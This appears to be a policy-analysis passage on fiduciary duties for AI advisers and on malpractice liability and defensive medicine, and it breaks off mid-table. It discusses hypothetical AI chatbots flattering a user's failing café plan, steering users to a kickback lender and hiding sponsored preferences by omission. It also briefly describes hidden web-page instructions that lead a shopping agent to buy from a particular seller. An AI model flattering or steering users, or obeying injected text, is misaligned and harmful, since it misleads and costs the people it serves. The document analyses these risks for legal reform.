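According to TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the legal scholar Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some online companies already had a fiduciary relationship with their users. The law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain popularized the idea more than a decade later under the name "information fiduciaries". Balkin reasoned that these companies hold people's personal data much as a financial adviser handles clients' assets, and should therefore owe users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality.

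Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to the fiduciary proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Facebook earned nearly all its money from advertising, so it gained when people spent longer on the site and revealed more about themselves. If users would be better off spending less time there, the directors could not act in their interest without costing the shareholders money. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would distract governments from changing the business itself.

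Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that duties to patients and clients in medicine and finance already coexist with duties to shareholders, and sometimes override them. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so if a statute forbids a brokerage from taking kickbacks, its directors do not betray the shareholders by refusing them.

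This answers the legal part of the objection better than the economic part. A company barred from taking kickbacks still has a reason to look for a similar arrangement that is legal. The duty on brokers raised annuity buyers' returns by only a quarter of a percentage point a year. Loyalty is also harder to sustain when the conflict is constant. A brokerage can sell a client a cheap fund and still make money, but a company funded by advertising has a conflict in every conversation. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore stronger against an assistant funded by advertising than against one funded by subscriptions.

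Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, gives a different reason why the original proposal never took hold. People did not give Facebook a defined task or trust it as they trust a doctor. But companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites the kind of trust that fiduciary law exists to protect.

### Three current proposals

Marks wants courts to impose the duty case by case. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose it on companies that offer AI agents, which book, buy or apply for things for the user. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would create duties for agents that users authorise to act for them on large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million American customers.

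| | Marks | Genasci Smith and colleagues | Warner's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a breach | The deployer | The developer and the deployer | The provider of the agent |
| When the duty begins | When the system invites trust and users rely on it | When the agent acts with authority from the user | When the user authorises the agent to act on a large platform |
| Conflicts of interest | Bars self-dealing and kickbacks | Requires disclosure and bars harmful steering | Bars gains at the user's expense |
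| Flattery | Bars exploiting emotional reliance | Has no specific rule | Has no specific rule, but bars foreseeable harm |
| Main enforcer | Courts | Regulators as well as courts | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

Warner published his bill as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it was pending in the Senate's commerce committee when the firm wrote. The Stanford brief, dated August, still describes it as a discussion draft. The wording discussed below comes from the June draft, and Congress may change it.

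### Which company owes the duty

Because a court cannot look for a motive in software, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) to use objective standards, which compare what the system did with what a reasonable person would have done. A system that does a fiduciary's job would be held to a fiduciary's standard. This could make disloyalty much easier for users to prove. The woman who held too many of her employer's shares had to prove why her adviser kept quiet, whereas a chatbot's user would need to show only that a loyal adviser would have spoken. Marks accepts the approach but objects that it does not settle when a system is doing a fiduciary's job.

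The objective standard describes the behaviour, but a company must still be held responsible for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that fiduciary law works largely by deterrence, and that fines do not deter software that does not care about money. Warner's draft awkwardly places the duties on the agent itself. It then requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and attributes to the provider any "pattern or practice" of violations. The provider might therefore not be liable for a single serious breach if its measures were reasonable. The draft also bars conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", although it defines such an agent as software, which does not benefit from anything. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, but Congress could easily make that explicit.

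Whether the duty falls on the developer or the deployer affects which failures it covers. Suppose a bank builds its chatbot on another company's model. If the chatbot favours the bank's loans because the bank told it to, a duty on the bank, as deployer, covers this. If the chatbot agrees with whatever customers say, the cause is probably the developer's training. The bank cannot retrain the model, but it can test it, complain or buy a different one. Marks's rule would affect the developer only through such pressure from the bank, while the Stanford proposal would apply to the developer directly.

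Cheong, Hua and colleagues warn in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a duty on everyone could penalise companies with little control over the result. A sensible compromise would be to make each company answer for what it could have changed. The developer would answer for training, and the deployer for its instructions, marketing and choice of model.

### When the duty begins

Marks would have a court look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system described itself in conversation, and how people relied on it. The maker of an app sold as a personal money coach would be far more likely to owe a duty than the maker of a general chatbot that a lonely user has decided to treat as an oracle. A chatbot that tells a user to trust it as he would his doctor could help create a duty that its deployer never meant to accept. The duty would cover only what the system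 had in effect undertaken to do.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on these companies. Their argument relies on agency law, which covers a person (the agent) who acts for another (the principal). The principal must directly control the agent's actions, and users do not control developers or deployers. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want a statute modelled on the federal law on retirement plans, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The statute would first cover sectors such as healthcare and finance.

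The argument about control does not defeat Marks's position, because courts have also recognised fiduciary relationships without agency law, from the facts of trust and dependence. But in 2018 an appeals court struck down the wider duty on financial advisers because it saw no special trust between salesperson and customer, and judges could well say the same of a chatbot and its user. Courts are free to start imposing a duty of loyalty now, as Marks says, but they would probably proceed slowly and disagree with one another.

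A company will try to avoid the duty if it can. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* says a provider may call itself a fiduciary, a contractor with limited obligations, or a supplier of technology that leaves all the risk with the user. Some providers already take the last position in their terms of service. Marks would not let boilerplate terms cancel a duty that the product itself had created, and Warner's draft rules out waiver by contract or by any form of consent. Neither rule stops a company from describing its product more modestly. Under Marks's test, a chatbot that often says it is not an adviser may create no duty, even if people keep following its advice.

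A larger gap in the Stanford proposal and Warner's draft is that the duty begins only when the system acts for the user, which leaves out chatbots that only talk. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife has delegated nothing to it, yet models were most likely to side with the user on this sort of question.

### A loan with a kickback

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and gives priority to users' interests. The Stanford brief develops mainly the part about conflicts. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require developers and deployers to:

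1. disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions
2. keep the agent from steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests
3. use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless he gives informed consent to another use, such as advertising or training models
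4. obtain the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find him a three-year, $10,000 loan and apply for it. One lender charges 9% a year and another charges 14%, on otherwise equal terms. The second lender pays the assistant's deployer $200 per customer, and the deployer has told the assistant to prefer that lender. If the assistant complies, the user will pay about $860 more in interest.

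The deployer breaches the first obligation if it hides the $200. It breaches the second even if it discloses the money, because the steering costs the user a material sum. A rule that required only disclosure would allow that steering. The fourth obligation adds less. The assistant would have to ask the user before applying, but he might agree because he had never seen the 9% offer.

Under Marks's proposal, the duty of loyalty bars the payment as a kickback. The user would first have to persuade a court that the duty existed, which should be fairly easy if the company sold the product as a loan adviser and harder if it was a general assistant. Warner's draft would also cover the case when the assistant applied through a large platform, since no borrower reasonably expects his own agent to choose the worse of two otherwise equal loans.

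### A café that will fail

Now suppose a man plans to leave his job and put his $40,000 of savings into a café. He tells a chatbot that rent and wages will come to $12,000 a month and that he will make $4 on each customer after ingredients. He therefore needs 100 customers a day to break even, but he mentions that the last café on the site had about 60. At that rate he would lose $4,800 a month and run out of money in a little over eight months. The chatbot praises his courage and helps him choose a name. He pays a flat subscription, and no advertiser is involved.

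None of the four obligations deals with this. The company has no commercial relationship to disclose and has not steered him towards a product. If he later asks an agent to sign the lease, it will ask for his consent and he will give it. The third obligation has a small indirect effect, because the company would need his permission to train on his conversation or his thumbs-up. That might reduce the number of ratings, but the remaining ones could still reward flattery.

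Marks's ban on exploiting emotional reliance comes closer, and might well apply to a companion app that had encouraged the man to confide in it every night and praised his plan so that he would keep using it. It fits less well if he asked a business chatbot once and got a cheerful answer. The man's better argument would then be the duty of care, which Marks would match to the system's purpose and abilities. A competent business adviser would have noticed the missing 40 customers. Cheong and colleagues doubt that courts could apply such a standard to AI systems yet, because no profession has established what careful AI advice looks like. That is a serious difficulty for hard questions, but arithmetic is enough to find the flaw in the café plan.

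Agency law has another rule that addresses flattery better than the ban on self-dealing does. Kolt explains that an agent must make reasonable efforts to inform the principal of facts that are material to the agent's task. A flatterer often misleads by leaving such facts out. Kolt notes that it is hard to tell what an AI system "knows". That hardly matters in the café case, because the man typed in the figures himself.

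*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) goes furthest in applying the fiduciary idea to flattery. Erickson wants companies to stop maximising engagement at the expense of users' well-being, and to build chatbots that gently challenge users' impulses. To the objection that such a chatbot would override people's choices, Erickson replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority, and can warn about a risk while still providing the information. The chatbot could point out the shortfall, then help the man with the name if he still wanted to go ahead. However, a company might reduce this to a standard warning that users ignore.

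Users may also find disloyalty easier to prove than the clients of human advisers do. A financial adviser rarely records that he kept quiet to protect his fee, but an AI company tests different versions of a model on large numbers of users and keeps the results. If its records showed that it had chosen a version it knew to be more flattering because subscribers stayed longer, a court could plausibly find that it had put its own interests ahead of theirs. Pleasing the client would then be a breach of loyalty as well as of care. Companies might respond by no longer measuring flattery, so a law that relied on this evidence would also have to require the measurements.

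### When several parties give the instructions

A human agent usually knows who the client is, but Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI system has no single master, because the company that trains the model, the one that runs it, the one that builds a product on it and the user all shape what it does. Agency law allows an agent to serve several principals if all of them give informed consent. Users cannot consent to instructions they don't know about, and deployers give theirs in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the conversation and that users do not normally see.

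In the earlier example of the bank's chatbot, the developer has trained the model to refuse to help with fraud. The bank has told it to discuss only the bank's own accounts and to assure customers that no rival pays more. A customer asks where to keep $20,000. The bank pays 2% and a rival pays 4%, a difference of $400 a year.

The developer's rule should prevail even if the customer objects. Cheong and colleagues warn that a system with undivided loyalty to its user could become an "AI henchman" that ignores safety rules on his behalf. The bank's limit on topics is also acceptable if the customer knows about it, because a bank clerk works under the same limit and customers can look elsewhere. The false assurance is not acceptable, because it uses the customer's own adviser to deceive him. A workable rule would let a deployer narrow what the adviser does but not turn it against the user. Anthropic's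 constitution for its Claude models makes a similar distinction.

Someone still has to find out what instructions the bank gave the model. Cheong and colleagues note that models instructed to favour sponsored products did so without outright lies, by leaving things out and framing the choice. An investigator who saw only the answers could not tell a deliberate policy from careless testing. Warner's draft requires records of an agent's actions, and it would be useful to also record who told the agent to take them. Kolt mentions a stronger measure, a presumption of disloyalty that the company would have to rebut by showing how the system's actions served the user.

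Sometimes a third party causes an AI adviser to act disloyally. A web page can contain hidden instructions to buy from a particular seller, and a shopping agent may follow them because it cannot reliably distinguish them from the user's request. Neither the developer nor the deployer has betrayed the user in that case, so a duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable precautions, fits better than a duty of loyalty.

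Even loyalty to "the user" is ambiguous when one model serves millions of people. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, hold that a system with many principals must aggregate their interests. Suppose a warmer version of a model slightly pleases 95 users in 100 and encourages dangerous delusions in the other five. A developer might approve it, depending on how it weighs small pleasures against large harms. Marks instead ties the duty to the particular relationship in which it arose, so the benefit to the 95 could not excuse the harm to the five. That suits the purpose of fiduciary law better, since a doctor cannot defend harming one patient by pointing out that the others are happy.

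### Breaches nobody would sue over

Suppose an assistant steers ten million users to products that cost them an average of $3 too much. The users lose $30 million in total, but few will notice and nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $3. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore conclude that private lawsuits could not enforce the duty alone, even if Congress gave users the right to sue. Their second obligation might not cover the case either, because it forbids only steering that "materially" undermines the user's interests. A court that looked at one purchase could call $3 immaterial, so a statute should let courts consider the total loss.

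Warner's draft addresses this problem well by requiring the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. A penalty of only $10 per user would total $100 million in the example, more than three times what the users lost. The size of the fine matters less than the chance of getting caught, however. If the FTC caught one such scheme in five, the expected penalty would be $20 million, and a company that kept the full $30 million would still come out ahead.

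The draft also lets the FTC recognise independent bodies to certify agents, and a certified agent would be presumed to comply. No certifier may get most of its revenue from a single provider. That rule would not have fixed the audits in Gujarat, because a certifier with ten clients can still lose any of them by being strict. The draft does not specify who chooses the certifier, and the FTC could improve the scheme by assigning certifiers itself.

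The FTC can already act against some conflicts without the bill. It can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for endorsers to disclose connections that might affect their credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, and that it is unclear how it will treat agents that favour their makers. They also want companies to report incidents to the FTC when an agent acts without authority, causes financial damage or departs seriously from instructions. The lender's kickback could be reportable as financial damage, but praise for a bad café plan probably would not be, because the chatbot did what the man wanted and he made the investment himself.

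A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce against flattery, even when the loss is large. The café owner has lost enough to sue, but he must show that he would have listened to a warning, and the chatbot's records may undermine that claim by showing how determined he was. A regulator with power over advice as well as transactions could test the chatbot without having to prove what any one customer would have done. It could submit the same café plan while posing as keen and hesitant owners, and count how often the chatbot mentions the missing customers to each.

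## Holding professionals liable: malpractice and defensive practice

Malpractice liability is a professional's duty to pay for harm caused by work below the accepted standard. Like a claim under the duty of care, it requires no proof of motive, so in principle it covers a doctor who gave bad advice to please a patient or for money. But the café owner would have to show in court that he would have acted on a warning, and patients who sue their doctors face similar hurdles.

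### What a claimant must prove

Under English and American law, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove four things:

1. The doctor owed the patient a duty of care, which is rarely in doubt once treatment has begun.
2. The doctor's work fell below the accepted standard.
3. The lapse caused the harm. If a doctor carelessly misses a tumour that nobody could have cured, the claim usually fails.
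4. The patient suffered a loss that the law compensates, such as lost earnings or pain.

In most industries, a court can decide that the usual practice is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug company liable for sending out tugs without working radios, although few tugs carried them. Doctors have largely set their own standard, because courts rely on other doctors to testify about what a competent colleague would have done. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The House of Lords added in 1997 that those doctors' opinion must have a logical basis.

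A malpractice standard based on custom does little to correct a bad habit that most of the profession shares. If nearly every doctor in a district prescribes antibiotics for colds, a doctor who does the same meets the standard. A doctor who refuses may have to explain why he departed from custom if the patient turns out to have pneumonia.

Courts occasionally find professionals negligent even when they followed customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40 for the disease, which affected only about 1 in 25,000 of them. Washington State's supreme court still found her doctors negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless.

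### A test worth half its price

Suppose a test costs $400 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $200,000 harm. Its expected benefit is $200, so a patient who paid his own bills would be better off without it.

The doctor pays nothing for the test. If he skips it, the harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Suppose half of the patients harmed this way would sue, and each lawsuit would cost the doctor $100,000 in lost time, distress and damage to his reputation, none of which his insurance covers. Skipping the test then costs him an expected $50, so he orders it. An insured patient has no reason to object. If the doctor does the same for 1,000 patients, their insurers will spend $400,000 to prevent one harm worth $200,000.

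This is defensive practice, in which a professional chooses advice or treatment to lower their own risk of a lawsuit rather than to help the client. Liability can also lead to better decisions. If the test cost $100, it would be worth ordering, and the threat of a lawsuit would prompt a doctor who might otherwise not have bothered. But the doctor saves himself $50 whether the test costs $100, $400 or $4,000, so fear of a lawsuit doesn't help him distinguish worthwhile tests from wasteful ones.

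A lawsuit can be a large personal burden even when an insurer pays the damages. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* reports that the typical American doctor spends nearly 11% of his career with a malpractice claim open against him.

Defensive practice can also change the standard of care. Once most doctors order the $400 test, a doctor who skips it has departed from custom and is more likely to lose in court. The Doctors Company's *Billions for Defense* argues that fear of lawsuits has already shaped what doctors regard as normal, so nobody can tell how many sincerely believe a defensive step is good medicine. The company sells malpractice insurance, so it has an interest in the subject, but the argument is plausible.

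### Liability in the laboratory

Liability can work very well under simpler conditions. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, with Matthias Sutter, tested their theory of credence goods in 2011 on 936 students, who played sellers and customers for 16 rounds. Each customer was equally likely to need a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller learned which one the customer needed. Customers paid the seller's price whether or not the treatment solved their problem, and gained 10 points if it did. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

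The researchers varied four conditions. Under liability, sellers could not provide less treatment than a customer needed. Under verifiability, they could not charge for a treatment they hadn't provided. In some groups, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, which let sellers build a reputation. In some, customers could choose among four competing sellers. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved without verifiability.

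| | No liability | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor competition | 18% | 84% |
| Reputation | 27% | 72% |
| Competition | 13% | 92% |
| Both | 14% | 96% |

Without liability, reputation or competition, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53% of the customers who needed the expensive one. Customers who had just been undertreated in this way were much less likely to trade in the next round. Competition lowered prices and so brought more customers into the market, but sellers kept undertreating them. Verifiability achieved only 16% of the possible gain on its own, and 46% when combined with both reputation and competition, although the theory had predicted that it would work as well as liability.

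These results favour liability over reliance on the market, but liability in the experiment was a rule that nobody could break. Customers did not have to find a lawyer, prove a lapse or persuade a court, and no careful seller lost a case. Sellers paid for the treatments they provided, so they had little reason to provide too much. The doctor in the $400 test example, by contrast, orders too much because someone else pays. Customers also did not arrive with a treatment in mind, so the experiment can't show how liability affects client-pleasing.

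### Heart patients and soldiers

To measure defensive practice, researchers need to compare similar patients whose doctors face different legal risks. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, made this comparison using changes in state law. They examined all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that adopted reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% relative to other states, with no substantial change in deaths or complications.

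NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a summary of this work, adds that reforms that limited liability only indirectly had no substantial effect on spending. Direct reforms had a larger effect on spending for patients with narrowed arteries than for heart attack patients, probably because doctors have more discretion in less urgent cases. The extra care that liability had prompted may have done some good, but it cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

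Caps only reduce liability. The American military offers a rare chance to see what happens when there is no liability, because active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Their families and retired personnel can sue, as can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), Frakes and Gruber studied the records of nearly 12 million people in this system from 2003 to 2013.

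A simple comparison of costs on and off base could mislead, because base hospitals may be cheaper for reasons other than immunity from lawsuits. Suppose that treating a soldier costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off it, while treating a family member costs $9,500 on base and $10,000 off it. Base hospitals are then 10% cheaper for soldiers, who can't sue over care there, and 5% cheaper for family members, who can. This suggests that immunity accounts for the 5-point difference. Frakes and Gruber made this kind of comparison and also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to places where they could sue.

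Both methods showed that immunity reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Deaths and readmissions gave no sign that patients did worse, although the researchers did not consider this conclusive. In the published version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), they call the evidence on spending "suggestive".

The effect in civilian medicine could be larger or smaller. Military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, whereas a doctor who charges for each test may order it both for the income and for protection against a lawsuit. Soldiers are also healthier than most patients. Doctors on a base treat both soldiers and their families, and if they follow the same habits with everyone, the comparison will understate the effect of immunity.

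A study of fainting suggests that doctors outside the military also respond to legal risk. In *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, Quinn, Chung and colleagues (2020) analysed 519,724 emergency visits and found that hospitals admitted 19% of the lower-risk patients. For each additional malpractice claim per 100,000 people, the admission rate was 7 percentage points higher. However, places with many claims may differ in other ways that affect admissions.

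### Why doctors' own estimates are higher

In May 2003, during a crisis in malpractice insurance, David Studdert and his colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* reports that 824 doctors replied, 65% of those asked, and that 93% of them said they practised defensively. When doctors described their most recent defensive act, 43% mentioned a scan or other imaging that the patient did not need.

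The 93% is a share of doctors, while the 5% from the military study is a share of spending, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If 93% of doctors each ordered one needless test a year, almost all doctors would practise defensively, but spending would barely change. Estimates of how much spending goes to defensive practice also vary widely. The Fiscal Times' *How Much Does Fear Malpractice Lawsuits Drive Health Care Costs* (2018) mentions an earlier claim that defensive practice consumed 26% of American health spending, which it says few people took seriously.

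Mixed motives partly explain why surveys find more defensive medicine than natural experiments do. Suppose a doctor orders 100 scans and labels 30 of them defensive. If he could no longer be sued, he might still order 25 of those 30 because the patient wants reassurance, or because he would worry without the result. A survey would count all 30 as defensive, while a natural experiment would detect only the 5 he stopped ordering. *Litigation Following Surgery for Acute Traumatic Facial Injuries* cites an estimate that 2.9% of hospital costs were purely defensive and another 10.1% somewhat defensive, so including the second group more than quadruples the total.

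Surveys may also exaggerate defensive practice because doctors have campaigned for decades for limits on lawsuits, and because the Pennsylvania survey covered risky specialties in an unusually bad year. But natural experiments can miss defensive habits that doctors learned in training and no longer think of as defensive. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, add that doctors often know little about their state's law and hardly respond to real differences in their legal exposure, so a cap on damages may go unnoticed and leave their behaviour unchanged. Natural experiments are a better guide than surveys to what a change in the law would save in the short run, but they are less useful for judging how much fear has shaped medicine overall.

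### Does liability improve care?

Needless tests might be acceptable if liability also prevented careless treatment. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether care was better where doctors faced more legal risk. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

| What the studies measured | Found no association | Found a limited or partial one |
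|---|---|---|
| Births, such as injuries to the baby | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety and patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

They concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Most of the studies compared more liability with less, so this finding doesn't show that abolishing liability would be harmless. Sage and Underhill point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured legal risk by claims or insurance costs, which rise when doctors are careless. If liability improves care but bad care also brings lawsuits, the two effects can cancel out in the data.

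According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, few injured patients ever sue, and courts and insurers pay many invalid claims. Liability may therefore deter malpractice poorly. Paid claims aren't random, though. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* found that doctors with past paid claims were more likely to have others later.

The clinical standard the law sets for doctors may affect the quality of care more than the damages it makes them pay. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found some evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard. They found no evidence that treatment got worse when states capped damages.

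### Keeping patients content

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless and brusque doctor has a 4% chance of facing a lawsuit each year. Taking more care would cut it to 3%, and being more agreeable would cut it to 2%. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would work on his manner first. Research on complaints suggests that manner does matter a great deal.

Gerald Hickson and his colleagues compared six years of unsolicited complaints with the legal records of 645 doctors at Vanderbilt. A news report from Vanderbilt University Medical Center says that 10% of the doctors received 50% of the complaints. Surgeons with two or more lawsuits or settlements had an average of 35.1 complaints, against 6.1 for surgeons with none. Patient Safety Solutions' *Relation of Complaints about Physicians to Outcomes* (2017) notes that the link between complaints and lawsuits remained after adjustment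 for each doctor's clinical workload, which matters because busy surgeons have more patients who might complain or sue. Hickson's explanation, in another Vanderbilt report, was that "What sends people to lawyers are perceptions, not necessarily medical facts."

A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to keep patients content, beyond any bonus tied to a satisfaction score. Much of what he might do, such as listening, explaining and apologising, is harmless or good. Hultman, Gwyther and colleagues (2015) say in *Stuck In a Moment* that programmes which help doctors reduce complaints also reduce lawsuits. Complaints reveal something about the quality of care too. Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2017 study in which surgeons who had received more complaints also had more patients with complications.

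When sound advice is unwelcome, liability gives the doctor another reason to do what the patient wants. A patient who is refused an antibiotic may complain, and may sue if he later turns out to have a serious infection. A patient who gets a needless antibiotic will seldom do either, and strangers who later fall ill from resistant bacteria could never trace their illness to that prescription.

Doctors who provide more care seem to face fewer malpractice claims. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* (Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2015) linked more than 18 million hospital admissions in Florida between 2000 and 2009 to claims against 24,637 doctors. Internists in the lowest fifth for spending averaged $19,725 in hospital charges per admission, adjusted for patients' characteristics and diagnoses, and had a 1.5% chance of an incident the following year that led to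 a claim. Those in the highest fifth averaged $39,379 and had a 0.3% chance.

The researchers found a similar pattern in childbirth, after excluding women with a clear medical reason for a caesarean. The fifth of obstetricians with the lowest caesarean rates performed caesareans in 5.1% of deliveries and had a 5.7% chance of a claim. For the fifth with the highest rates, the figures were 31.6% and 2.7%. The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared the same doctor in different years, so lasting differences in skill or manner can't fully explain it.

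Internists in the study averaged 142 admissions a year. At that rate, the difference between the lowest- and highest-spending fifths is about $2.8 million a year in hospital charges, and the risk of a claim is 1.2 percentage points lower in the highest fifth. Hospitals usually collect less than they charge, but the doctor gets the full benefit of the lower risk without paying any of the charges.

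The study doesn't show that higher spending protects doctors from being sued, or that these doctors were trying to please anyone. More testing may prevent errors, in which case some of the money was well spent. Jena and colleagues also suggest that when treatment seems exhaustive, patients may be less likely to sue and juries less likely to blame the doctor. Only this second explanation supports the idea that liability rewards the appearance of effort. They had no data on medical errors, so they couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

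The military's rules would allow a better test, because soldiers can't sue for malpractice but their families can. Researchers could compare how often doctors at base clinics prescribe antibiotics for colds to each group. If liability makes doctors more inclined to please patients, family members should get antibiotics more often than soldiers, and the difference should be largest among patients who asked for them.

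### When fear makes a doctor refuse

Liability can also make doctors less obliging. In the Pennsylvania survey, 42% of doctors had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue. Jena and colleagues cite a survey of British hospital doctors in which 21% avoided risky procedures and 9% refused to treat risky patients. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability* describes earlier research that found older Americans with shoulder conditions had more surgery in states where doctors faced less legal risk.

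A doctor who fears being sued will agree to or refuse a patient's request depending on which is more likely to end in a lawsuit. A needless scan rarely injures anyone, while a missed diagnosis might, so the doctor agrees to the scan. Surgeons with the same fear refuse needless back operations, which can leave the patient worse off in a way that is easy to blame on the surgeon. In childbirth the risk often lies in not operating, which may be why obstetricians respond to legal pressure by performing more caesareans.

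Liability therefore discourages advisers from pleasing clients when what the client wants could visibly hurt him, but encourages it when the cost falls on an insurer or the public. Refusing a client is not always sound advice either, since a doctor who turns away a complicated patient reduces his own risk but leaves the patient ill.

### Hedged opinions

Lawyers and accountants can practise defensively by qualifying their advice. Suppose a company asks its lawyer whether it can safely end a contract. The lawyer thinks the company has a 90% chance of winning if the other side sues, but writes only that "a court might take a different view". He can't be proved wrong, but the client can't tell whether the risk of losing is 10% or 60%. American tax lawyers reduce this vagueness by using recognised grades of confidence, such as "more likely than not", which means a chance above 50%.

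Liability and regulation can make caution automatic. After the US Treasury tightened its rules on written tax advice in 2005, many advisers added a disclaimer to every email, even those unrelated to tax. The Treasury dropped those rules in 2014, partly because the disclaimers confused clients. When every email carries the same warning, clients can't use it to judge which advice is risky. Users of cautious chatbots may have the same problem.

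For auditors, liability can counter the wish to please the client, because investors and lenders can be the ones who sue. An auditor who fears losing a client will hesitate to warn that the company may fail, but expecting lenders to sue over a missing warning gives the auditor a reason to issue one. Courts have limited this effect. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make auditors liable to a lender for mere negligence, because one careless audit could expose them to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. The limit protects auditors from ruin, but it also leaves many people who rely on an audit unable to sue if it was careless.

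### Reforms

Most American reforms have tried to make lawsuits rarer or cheaper. California, for example, limited damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases to $250,000 from 1975 until the end of 2022. Such caps seem to reduce defensive spending somewhat without an obvious loss of quality. Newswise describes a study by Daniel Kessler and others in which the supply of doctors was 3.3% higher three years after states adopted caps or similar reforms.

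Caps place the burden on the worst-injured patients. Someone whose pain and suffering a jury valued at $1 million would have received $250,000 for it in California. Caps also do little to reduce the doctor's $50 in the example of the $400 test, because that figure came from lost time, distress and harm to reputation, and the insurer would have paid the damages anyway.

A guideline safe harbour protects a doctor who follows an approved guideline. If the guideline advises against the $400 test, he can skip it without fear of liability, and if it advises against antibiotics for colds, he can show the patient that he isn't simply being difficult. A safe harbour is more likely than a cap on damages to help a doctor give unwelcome advice, because it protects him only if he follows the guideline. It works only where the evidence is clear enough to support a guideline, and a bad or outdated guideline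 would protect bad advice. There is little evidence of how safe harbours work in practice. Maine tried one in the 1990s with guidelines in four specialties, and doctors hardly ever used them as a defence in court.

No-fault schemes pay injured patients whether or not anyone was negligent. New Zealand has had one since 1974, and patients whose injuries it covers generally can't sue for compensation. Virginia and Florida adopted narrower schemes in the late 1980s for babies who suffer severe brain injuries during birth. No-fault schemes can compensate more injured patients, and they give doctors less reason to practise defensively. But they can't deter carelessness by themselves, so another body must discipline careless doctors. If that body acts on patients' complaints, doctors will still have a reason to avoid annoying patients.

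Evidence on all these reforms is limited, even in obstetrics, where lawsuits are common. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* found only 14 evaluations. Four of them compared results before and after a change without a control group, and two were narrative reviews.

Mello and colleagues, like Sage and Underhill, favour enterprise liability, which makes the hospital primarily responsible for negligence within it. A hospital can change procedures that one doctor can't, and it treats enough patients to learn from its mistakes. It may also weigh the $400 test more sensibly. If an insurer pays the hospital a fixed sum per patient, the hospital pays for the test itself. Even if every harmed patient sued and recovered the full $200,000, skipping the test would cost the hospital $200 on average, so skipping it would save money. A hospital that bills for each test would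 still have an incentive to order it.

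## Holding AI companies liable for advice

Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice can sue its developer or deployer. American and English law allow four main kinds of claim, and a claimant can bring several at once.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed him care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused the harm | No profession has set a standard for AI advice, and he may have ignored better advice |
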